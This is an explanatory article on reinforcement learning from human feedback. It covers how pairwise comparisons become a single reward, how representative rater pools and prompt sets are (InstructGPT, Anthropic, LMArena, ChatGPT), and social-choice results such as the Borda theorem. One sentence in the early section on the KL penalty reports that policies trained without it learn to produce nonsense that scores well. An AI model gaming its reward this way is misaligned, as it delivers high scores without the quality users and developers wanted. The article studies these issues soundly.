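# Unrepresentative prompts and the limits of a single reward function in reinforcement learning from human feedback

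## How human comparisons become one reward function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its behaviour. With language models, people read two or more answers to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a scoring function to those choices, then train the model to write answers that score well. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful tone. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with it. As of late 2026, RLHF is one part of a longer process called post-training, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Other parts include fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. RLHF is still the main method for the part that deals with human preferences.

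The people who make the comparisons, and the messages they see, may differ from the finished model's users and the messages they send. The scoring function also gives each answer a single number, even though people want different things.

### Comparisons, reward model, policy

RLHF starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned to answer questions, using examples of good answers. These examples are expensive to write, and for qualities like politeness or creativity there is often no single correct answer to imitate. It is easier for people to compare two answers than to write a good one.

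The first step is to collect comparisons. The model produces at least two responses to a prompt, the message a person sends to it, and a rater chooses between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second response. Many such records make up a preference dataset. Raters sometimes give more detail than a choice. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but the developers reduced the answer to a binary choice before training, as Lambert notes in the chapter *Preference Data*.

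In the second step, developers train a reward model on the dataset. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the rejected one.

The third step trains the policy, which is the language model itself. It writes responses to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard around the time of ChatGPT, Lambert reports 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this last step. The quantity that the policy maximises is

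average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of responses have changed, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on responses like those the raters saw. Without it, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) report in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

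*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. DPO still fits a reward, implicit in how far each response's probability has moved from its starting value, and it makes the same assumption about how scores produce choices.

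### The Bradley–Terry model and a 70/30 split

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Under it, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if the gap is 2. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

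Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and 70 choose A. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, because the formula gives 70% at that gap.

Policy training can widen that gap considerably. Rafailov and colleagues give a closed-form solution to the third step, in which the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, β = 1 would reproduce the raters' 70/30 split. With β = 0.1, A becomes (7/3)^10 times as likely as B, or roughly 4,800 to 1, even though 30 raters in 100 chose B.

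Whether anybody has lost something depends on what those 30 choices meant. Every rater may lean 70% towards A and might answer differently tomorrow, or 70 raters may firmly want A and 30 firmly want B. *Judging with Confidence*, a 2025 paper on automated judges, defines the population's preference as the average of each rater's probability of choosing a response, which is 0 or 1 for a firm rater. That average is 70% and the fitted gap is 0.85 in both cases.

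More data of the same kind does not help. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices determine the overall split and nothing else about the disagreement. The paper also allows for raters who have no preference and pick at random because they must answer. Its formulas, applied to the 70/30 split, give the following.

| Group of 100 raters | Expected choices of A | Same rater, asked twice, switches | Would tick "no preference" |
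|---|---|---|---|
| All lean 70% towards A | 70 | 42% of the time | 0 |
| 70 firmly want A, 30 firmly want B | 70 | never | 0 |
| 40 firmly want A, 60 have no preference | 70 | 30% of the time | 60 |

Two different raters disagree 42% of the time in all three groups. Asking the same rater twice measures the lasting part of the disagreement, and a "no preference" option measures the indifference. In general, a developer needs both. Averaging over more answers helps when raters waver from moment to moment, while a firm split between raters is a reason to give different people different responses. Saravanan and colleagues tested their procedures only on synthetic data, which is enough for a result about what data can reveal but doesn't show how common each group is among real raters. An earlier paper, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), reached the related conclusion that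 without information about the raters, a broad class of standard estimators cannot consistently recover how much reward gaps vary between users.

Raters often disagree. Casper and colleagues cite three early RLHF projects in which raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, 63% to 77% of the time. These figures alone don't establish which row of the table applies. Standard practice assumes the first, because the formula implicitly gives all raters the same underlying preferences, as Liu and colleagues point out. The third row deserves more attention than it usually gets. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that recorded choices range from stable preferences to answers with no preference behind them, and that developers should find out where on that range a choice falls before considering how to combine choices.

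With three responses, a single score for each may not even reproduce how raters split on every pair. Suppose 70 of 100 raters always rank A above B above C, and the other 30 always rank them in the opposite order. Every pair then splits 70/30. To match the splits for A and B and for B and C, A must score about 0.85 above B, and B about 0.85 above C. That puts A about 1.7 above C, so the formula predicts that 84% of raters prefer A to C, when only 70% do.

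A result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) implies that the fit instead minimises the average error over prompts and pairs of responses, weighted by how often each comparison occurs in the dataset. If all three pairs are equally common in the example, the fitted scores predict 64% for A over B and 76% for A over C. The ranking in such balanced data follows the Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often people prefer it to the others. If A against C is ten times as common as each other pair, the predictions fall to 61% and 71%, even though the raters' preferences have not changed. With enough data, the weights would not matter if the choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The choice of what to compare therefore distorts the scores more when one score cannot fit everyone.

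### Prompts, candidate responses and raters

Every preference dataset is built from three samples. *AIR* (2025), a study of dataset design, calls them instructions, response pairs and annotations, and varies each separately. Each sample can match or fail to match the user population, meaning the finished model's users and the prompts they send, though what counts as a match differs for each sample.

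A representative set of prompts contains each kind of request about as often as it occurs in real use, with the same share of coding questions, medical questions and messages in Swahili. Casper and colleagues observe that, in practice, people either chat with a model or write conversations offline, and that neither method guarantees a match with any particular distribution. Representativeness also depends on whether developers count messages or people. If a tenth of users send half of all messages, a representative sample of messages gives those users half the weight, whereas a sample that counts each person once gives them a tenth. The prompt distribution matters again in the third step, when developers train the policy, because the reward is averaged over prompts.

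Models, not users, generate the candidate responses. These should resemble what the finished model might say to users, but training changes what the model says. The usual remedy, according to Lambert, is to collect comparisons on responses from the current family of models and repeat this as the model changes. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Raters can also choose only the better of the responses they are shown, so if both are long and cautious, a rater who wanted two blunt sentences has no way to show it.

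Raters match the user population if their preferences on those prompts divide the same way as the users' do. Similar ages and nationalities are at best a proxy for that. Not everyone agrees that raters should be representative. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats representativeness as one of several design decisions, along with whether to draw raters at random and whether to drop those who give too many unexpected answers. It finds that existing projects make these decisions in very different ways and often don't state their reasons. A panel of programmers is better than a cross-section of the public at judging whether a program runs, but it is hard to see what would justify using such a panel to judge how blunt a reply should be. A rule that removes raters for unexpected answers could also remove exactly the 30 who firmly want B.

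A skewed pool of raters can cause training to move the policy against the wishes of most users. If 70% of users prefer A to B but only 45% of raters do, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.45/0.55), about −0.20, and training moves the policy towards B. A representative pool would restore the gap of 0.85, but the reward model would still have no record of which users make up the 30% who prefer B.

### Tractable and fundamental problems

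Casper and colleagues classify the two difficulties differently. They call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. The rater pools that OpenAI and Anthropic had described looked different from the general population, but they class unrepresentative raters as a tractable problem that better selection and training could address. They also class biased data collection as tractable, through better curation. They class the use of a single reward function for a diverse society as fundamental. They argue that fitting one reward model to many people without regard to their differences is a misspecified problem from the start, and that the majority's preferences prevail wherever people differ.

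In their appendix, however, they dismiss the last point as trivial and describe it as a limit of AI alignment in general, not of RLHF. That fits poorly with their own definition, because moving away from RLHF would not remove a limit of alignment as a whole. The label can also mislead in the other direction, because a developer who fits one reward model for each group of users still collects feedback, fits rewards and trains a policy, which is enough to count as RLHF in the survey. It seems more accurate to call the single score a modelling choice that developers can change, and to treat whose preference should win when everyone receives the same response as a question that remains under any method.

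The label "tractable" needs qualifying too, because Casper and colleagues also list failures in deployment among the fundamental problems. They argue that a finite sample cannot cover everything users might send and that real use always differs somewhat from training. They regard this as a marginal case and say that better sampling can and should reduce such failures. Better curation can therefore narrow the gap between the dataset and real use, but not close it.

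The survey recommends prompts that resemble deployment but over-represent cases that are difficult for the reward model, so a perfect copy of user traffic would not be the ideal dataset. Comparisons with predictable results provide less information. In the formula that Liu and colleagues give, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a rater picks the first response. Other things equal, a comparison that raters would settle 99 to 1 provides about a twenty-fifth of the information of one they would settle 50/50. A faithful copy of easy everyday traffic could therefore use up most of the budget on predictable comparisons.

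However, oversampling tilts any compromise between conflicting preferences towards the prompts that the developer chose to repeat, because the fit weights errors by how often each comparison occurs. A near-even split among raters may mean that the better response is hard to recognise, in which case more comparisons help. But the raters may also want different things, and then more comparisons only measure the size of the split more precisely.

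## Records of who rated the responses and which prompts they saw

Checking a preference dataset against the user population requires records of who rated the responses and which prompts they saw, as well as records of who uses the finished model and what they ask it. Two papers from 2022 describe the raters and prompts in some detail for early models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The largest study of ChatGPT use came out only in 2025, and it describes a much later product.

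### Contractors who rated customers' prompts

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a four-part screening test. They flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political material, and ranked several responses to the same prompt, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with researchers on both tasks. They also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which researchers graded from 1 to 7, with a soft cut-off of 6. In the fourth part, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that covered many groups, but it could not legally hire people by demographic criteria.

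The ranking test favours candidates who share the researchers' preferences. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model is aligned to "mostly our labelers and researchers".

Only 19 contractors, about half the team, answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% (four people) were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other nationalities had 5% each. About three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The contractors who did not answer may have had different backgrounds.

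Most of the prompts came from customers using the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, and contractors wrote the rest. The reward model's training set had 26,584 prompts from customers and 6,623, about a fifth, from contractors. All the prompts for training the policy came from customers. OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening passage and took at most about 200 from any one customer, so heavy users counted for less than they would in a random sample of messages. It also left out prompts from customers' finished products. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which tilted the group towards those employees' networks.

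Contractors sorted the customer prompts in the reward model's data into ten categories of use. Generating text, such as a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6%. Open-ended questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4%, rewriting 6.6% and summarising 4.2%, and four smaller categories made up the rest. An automatic classifier labelled about 96% of the data as English, but Ouyang and colleagues think the true share may be 99% or more. Only a tiny minority of the data was computer code.

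The contractors saw these prompts without their context. A contractor judging an advertisement for a product, for example, had to guess who would read it because they could not ask the customer. OpenAI told contractors to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, and generally also those that needed expertise they lacked. Both rules are reasonable ways to protect the quality of the ratings, but they exclude certain kinds of prompts, so the rated set differs from what customers sent.

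To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor rate most comparisons, so for most prompts the dataset can't show whether a second contractor would have chosen differently. Where several contractors rated the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the results carried over to other people. They hired a second set of raters without the screening test, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. They also split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data. This is decent evidence that the model did not just learn the quirks of a few individuals, but much weaker evidence about users. The new raters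 came from the same vendors as the original contractors. The original contractors had also preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, so people with quite different tastes might well agree on that comparison. Ouyang and colleagues call the contractors "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" whom the models would affect.

### Crowdworkers who wrote their own prompts

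*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic recruited its raters mainly from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The researchers invited workers in the United States who held the site's "Master" qualification. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept working with those whose conversations were the most sophisticated and varied. The regular team later had around 30 members, about half of them from Upwork, although the Mechanical Turk workers still produced at least 80% of its comparisons in a typical week. A larger group did occasional tasks, mostly trying to provoke bad behaviour from the model.

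Of the 28 regular workers who answered a survey, 68% were white, 82% were between 25 and 44, and none was over 54. Of the 115 people who answered in the larger group, 82% were white. Anthropic had also tried the international pool on Mechanical Turk but found the quality of its data considerably lower, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. Judging workers' conversations for sophistication may also favour fluent writers of English, whatever their preferences about responses.

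Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not select workers for agreeing with its researchers, and its workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. Its approach avoids removing people for having unusual preferences, but it makes careless workers harder to find, because a low agreement rate could come from carelessness or from unusual preferences.

The workers also wrote their own prompts, as people did for PRISM. They sent the model a message, read two responses, chose one and continued the conversation, typically making about four comparisons before it ended. The person judging the response therefore knew what the prompt was for, which largely solves the problem of missing context. But the workers were doing a paid task and didn't necessarily need the answer. Anthropic suggested things to try, such as asking for a summary in exactly two bullet points or asking the model whether it had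 a family. It also discouraged repetition, which ordinary users have no reason to avoid, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this led experienced workers towards more esoteric conversations.

In a separate part of the project, workers tried to make the model say something harmful, then picked the more harmful of two responses. These comparisons make up 44,000 of about 162,000, or 27%. Such attempts are probably a much smaller share of ordinary traffic, but Anthropic was deliberately oversampling difficult cases, a practice that Casper and colleagues later recommended.

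The dataset also lost most of its information about indifference. The instructions told workers to choose a button near the middle of the scale if both responses were equally good or bad. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison with the weakest grade, which was the closest the data came to a "no preference" answer, before reducing the remaining answers to binary choices.

Bai and colleagues' reward models predicted the crowdworkers' choices with well-calibrated probabilities. When the score gap implied a 73% chance of a choice, workers made it about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues add that this shows what users will prefer only "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution", a condition that could not be tested with the dataset.

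### What developers disclose now

Records for newer models are less complete. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score AI companies each year on how much they reveal about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies revealed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. Outsiders need information about both training data and use to check whether the raters and prompts were representative. Without information about users, they would have nothing to compare even a full account of the raters and prompts with.

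Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, which added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI also fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and British lawmakers questioned the delay in Google's report on Gemini 2.5.

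Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that seven of the index's 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports, while the index's team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. The scores are for training data as a whole, so the average would be the same whether a company listed all its web sources and revealed nothing about its raters or did the opposite. The index therefore supports the general claim that developers withhold more than they used to, but it doesn't show which of them still publish their raters' nationalities or the mix of their prompts. It also covers OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

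### Programming on Arena and on ChatGPT

Some preference data is public. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for the first, the second, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. It ranks models by these votes and has released some of the data, so developers can also train on it.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 of these judgements, from April to July 2025. A language model wrote a short description of each prompt's topic, a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into 400 groups, and another language model arranged the groups into broader categories, which the researchers corrected by hand. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, a figure that includes AI-related topics. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign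 that software developers and AI practitioners are overrepresented among the voters. This is plausible, but it is an inference from the prompts. A public log of earlier Arena votes identifies each voter only by a code derived from a network address. Unlike InstructGPT's survey, Arena's records therefore contain a great deal of information about the prompts but very little about the people.

Which model looks best on Arena depends partly on its mix of prompts, so anyone who uses the overall ranking also relies on that mix. Jung and colleagues compared the overall ranking of models with the ranking in each of 53 categories, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was over 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing.

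A reward model can be less sensitive to the mix of prompts than a ranking, because it scores each response in light of its prompt. If a large share of the prompts are about programming, the model's scores for recipes don't have to change. But the model has fewer recipe comparisons to learn from, and it may apply to recipes what it learned about length or formatting from programming prompts.

Over 1,000 prompts in the data contained only a greeting, such as "hi there". The two responses were often nearly the same, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% across all prompts. Jung and colleagues regard many of these choices as arbitrary, though some voters may care how a model says hello. Every voter had a tie button, so if most of these choices were arbitrary, offering a "no preference" option does not guarantee that indifferent people will use it. Greetings make up under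 1% of prompts, too few to distort the data much by themselves. The same is true of the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", which visitors asked 205 times. The problem is much larger if voters also choose arbitrarily when responses to ordinary prompts are close, but we can't tell from the greetings how often that happens.

Arena also has few prompts that would divide people by their values. In the category for history and geopolitics, Jung and colleagues found 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes, again under 1% of the total, though other categories may contain more. For 81 of these prompts, voters chose between a response that took a side and one that set out several viewpoints. The response that took a side won 54% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 44% to 65%, so the sample is too small to establish a general preference either way.

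Use of ChatGPT looks very different. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort a representative sample of messages from consumer accounts into 24 topics. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and health advice, made up 28.3%, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. In more than half of the writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to work on text they supplied. Requests to edit or critique such text made up 10.6% of all messages, and translation requests made up 4.5%. The nearest category in InstructGPT's customer prompts is rewriting, which included translation and made up 6.6%.

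Programming appears to be about seven times as common on Arena as on ChatGPT, but the true gap is uncertain, partly because the two studies used different categories. Counting all technical help on ChatGPT, not just programming, makes little difference, since that broader category had fallen to about 5% by mid-2025. The usage that Chatterji and colleagues left out matters more. The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* explains that the study excluded business, enterprise and education accounts, and all traffic through OpenAI's programming interface. Programmers are likely to be common in several of those groups. The study also excluded people under 18, people who weren't logged in and people who had opted out of training.

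Other assistants have different users. Coding made up 36% of the Claude use sampled in Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025, as quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI just released its biggest study on ChatGPT's users*. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five assistants had made public. Technical help averaged 12.4% of user requests across the five assistants and was highest for Claude, at 17.0%. The sample is a rough guide at best, because people choose which conversations to share and only 946 of the conversations came from Claude.

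| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, LMArena | Programming and AI-related topics | about 30% of prompts |
| Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT consumer accounts | Computer programming | 4.2% of messages |
| Yan and colleagues, shared chats, average of five assistants | Technical help | 12.4% of requests |
| Yan and colleagues, shared chats, Claude only | Technical help | 17.0% of requests |
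| Anthropic's report, Claude | Coding | 36% of its sample |

Arena's prompts would therefore be a poor match for ChatGPT's consumer accounts, but on this measure they are fairly close to those of Claude's users. Chatbots have different user populations, so each developer has to compare its data with its own traffic. Arena is also only one source of training data. A developer could add its own comparisons on cooking or tutoring, which would not appear in the Arena figures.

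English made up 61.8% of the shared conversations that Yan and colleagues collected and Japanese 18.0%, whereas InstructGPT's data was at least 96% English. The sample again includes only conversations that people chose to publish, but it would have to be very unusual to explain such a large difference.

A dataset that perfectly matched ChatGPT's users at the start of 2024 would have been noticeably wrong within 18 months, even if no individual user had changed. Technical help fell from nearly 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in a year, and non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70%. Among users whose first names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Adoption was also growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income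 ones.

### Rising standards among Arena voters

Individual users do change, at least in how easily they are satisfied. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only votes between models whose versions had not changed, so changes to the models could not explain any shift in the votes. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

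Changes in the prompts, such as greater difficulty, probably don't explain most of the rise. The log labels each prompt by language, difficulty and other features, and adjusting for these labels barely reduced the trend. Among easy English prompts, the rise was still 1.30 points a month. The log has no prompt text, however, so subtler changes in the prompts may explain some of the rise. The rise also appeared when Chen and colleagues compared each voter with the same voter's earlier verdicts, at 1.90 points a month. People who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote, which suggests that they had raised their standards before arriving.

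Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, although people rejected both responses more often. Reward models learn from these choices between two responses, so the evidence does not show that old preference data has stopped describing how present users choose. Tastes in individual responses could still have changed. A growing preference for short answers, for example, could help some strong models and hurt others without changing the average. The votes also stop in August 2024, before most current users' experience of AI.

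Changes in raters' standards are a bigger problem for data in which responses are graded one at a time. A rater who marked a response as acceptable in 2023 might have rejected it a year later, so a developer who pools such labels from both years mixes two standards. Chen and colleagues partly corrected for this by keeping some old models unchanged and continuing to collect verdicts on them. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from the other models' pairs and subtracted it from the verdicts on that model's own pairs. This cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

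## Mathematical results on how a single reward ranks responses

A reward model receives a prompt and a response, but not the date of the comparison or the identity of the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model. This can include the rater's income, the instructions the rater was following, or a lapse of attention. The paper proves that a reward fitted to everyone's pooled choices combines these hidden differences by the Borda count.

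### The Borda theorem

In an election under the Borda count, each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. For responses to a prompt, the equivalent is an average:

Borda count of A = share of raters who prefer A to another response, averaged over the other responses

According to the theorem, the fitted reward ranks responses in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so there is no sampling error, and it assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared. It also assumes a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score without affecting the scores of other responses.

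Training is complete when no small change to any score would improve the fit. In the Bradley–Terry model, this happens when each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. If we count a response's comparison with itself as a 50/50 split, all responses face the same opponents, so a higher score always gives a higher predicted average win rate. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

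The earlier 70/30 example with three responses illustrates the first step. The predictions for A, 64% against B and 76% against C, are both wrong, but they average to the true 70%.

This short version of the proof comes from Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research that treats RLHF as a kind of voting. Their version also covers cases where some responses come up more often than others. If developers draw both responses independently from the same source, the Borda count becomes a weighted average in which more frequent opponents count for more. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had the central equation before Bradley and Terry, and long before RLHF, but he assumed that the choices fit the model. The ranking holds even when the choices don't fit the model, which is what matters for RLHF.

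### Weak preferences outvoting strong ones

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary assistant that helps American high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else. Suppose high-income customers make up 80% of raters and the responses have the following utilities, or values to each person.

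| Raters | Share | Utility of aid information | Utility of other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Low-income | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Aid information has the higher average utility, but 80% of raters choose the other content. The fitted reward therefore scores the other content higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the starting model wrote both responses equally often, policy training with β = 0.1 would make the other content about a million times as likely as the aid information.

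More representative raters would not necessarily help. With these utilities, aid information has the higher average whenever low-income students make up more than one-eleventh of users (about 9%), but it wins the comparison only if they make up more than half. Between those two shares, a perfectly representative panel leads to the response with the lower average utility.

The reward does not reflect how strongly raters prefer a response, because the Borda count depends only on where the response stands in each rater's own ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count equals the response's percentile among the options, averaged over raters. A response ranks at the top for a rater whether it is slightly or vastly better than every alternative.

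That need not be a defect. Average utility requires a common scale for different people's gains, and a method that favours strong feelings can give control to whoever feels most strongly. The paper warns that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. It also shows that the reward does rank responses by average utility if people's departures from that average are independent from one response to the next and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for each. The college example does not meet these conditions because opinions about aid information vary far more than opinions about the other content.

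When the condition fails, a better algorithm can't recover the missing information from the same data. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest. Raters split evenly between A and B, and B has the higher average value, 1. If B is instead worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the others, raters still split evenly, but B's average is −1. Any method that uses only the choices must give the same answer in both cases, so it ranks the responses wrongly in at least one.

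These examples assume that people always choose what they prefer, however slight the preference. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) instead assume that each rater chooses noisily, following a Bradley–Terry model based on that rater's own utilities. RLHF without the penalty for distance still picks the Borda winner, but the winner can change because noisy choices carry some information about the strength of preferences. If the gap between two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula equals the utility difference in the table, high-income students choose the other content only 52% of the time, while low-income students choose aid information 73% of the time. Aid information then wins with 53% of all choices. If the utility differences count ten times as much, choices become less noisy and aid information loses with 42%. The result changes at a multiplier of about five.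 The college example is therefore most worrying where people act reliably on weak preferences. How reliably people act on their preferences also affects how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case, called distortion.

Noise also makes it useful to ask the same person again. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task can recover the ranking by average utility, which single comparisons cannot. The number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility between the options. But the method requires a user's repeated choices to be independent and the amount of noise to be known. People with firm preferences would repeat their answers, so repetition would not show how strong those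 preferences are. Repeated comparisons are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user, even across different prompts.

### How sampling changes which response comes first

With three or more responses, the choice of which ones to compare can decide the winner.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank A above B above C, and 40 rank B above C above A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so its Borda count, or average win rate, is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its Borda count is 70%. B therefore receives the highest reward, even though most raters prefer A. The fitted scores predict that 42% of raters prefer A to B, but 60% do. If the developer removes C, A receives the higher reward.

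The result depends on how often each comparison occurs. The following figures come from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the same 100 raters with different mixes of comparisons.

| How often raters compare A with B | Predicted share preferring A to B | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| As often as each other pair | 42% | B |
| Twice as often | 50% | A and B tie |
| Three times as often | 53% | A |
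| C never appears | 60% | A |

Each person's preferences are the same in every row. Unrepresentative sampling and disagreement make each other worse. If everyone shared one utility function that fitted the Bradley–Terry model, uneven sampling would only make some scores less precise. When people disagree in a way that one set of scores cannot reproduce, uneven sampling also affects which response ranks first, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions does not correct this effect.

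Pukdee and colleagues used synthetic data to compare choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model with choices that do not. When the choices followed the model, the average error in predicted preference shares fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 points with 131,072. When they did not, the error fell from 10.2 points to 6.6. The scores approached their target about equally well in both cases, so the difference in error remains because the target scores in the second case cannot reproduce the preferences.

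*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that if the Bradley–Terry model fits a set of preferences perfectly, changing a single pair to an even split can leave it unable to represent them all. The learned reward then becomes highly sensitive to which comparisons are in the data. Disagreement does not always prevent a fit, though, because the shares of people choosing each response in a pair can still match a single set of scores.

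The mix of raters can matter just as much. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes three groups of raters of nearly equal size, each with one firm preference among three responses and no preference on the other pairs. One response gets the highest reward when the first group makes up slightly less than a third of raters, and a different response does when it makes up slightly more. A policy that only maximises the reward would switch completely from one to the other. The usual penalty for distance from the starting model would soften the switch, since the rewards are almost equal at that point.

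Language models make the problem with C more likely because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, they often produce many versions of the same answer. In the example, every rater places C directly below B, so C could be a clumsier paraphrase of B. Each extra version can shift the rewards without adding a substantively new option. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near neighbours. It works only as well as its measure of similarity, because someone has to decide when two responses are close enough to count as the same.

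Developers can also change the voting rule unintentionally. If they collect several opinions on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, as Halpern and colleagues say many do, the fitted reward ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. This would put A first in the example, and in the college case it would erase the low-income students' choices. Developers can change the rule more deliberately by adjusting the weights in the fit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy found weights that make the reward follow the majority on every pair whenever some ranking can do so, which would again put A first.

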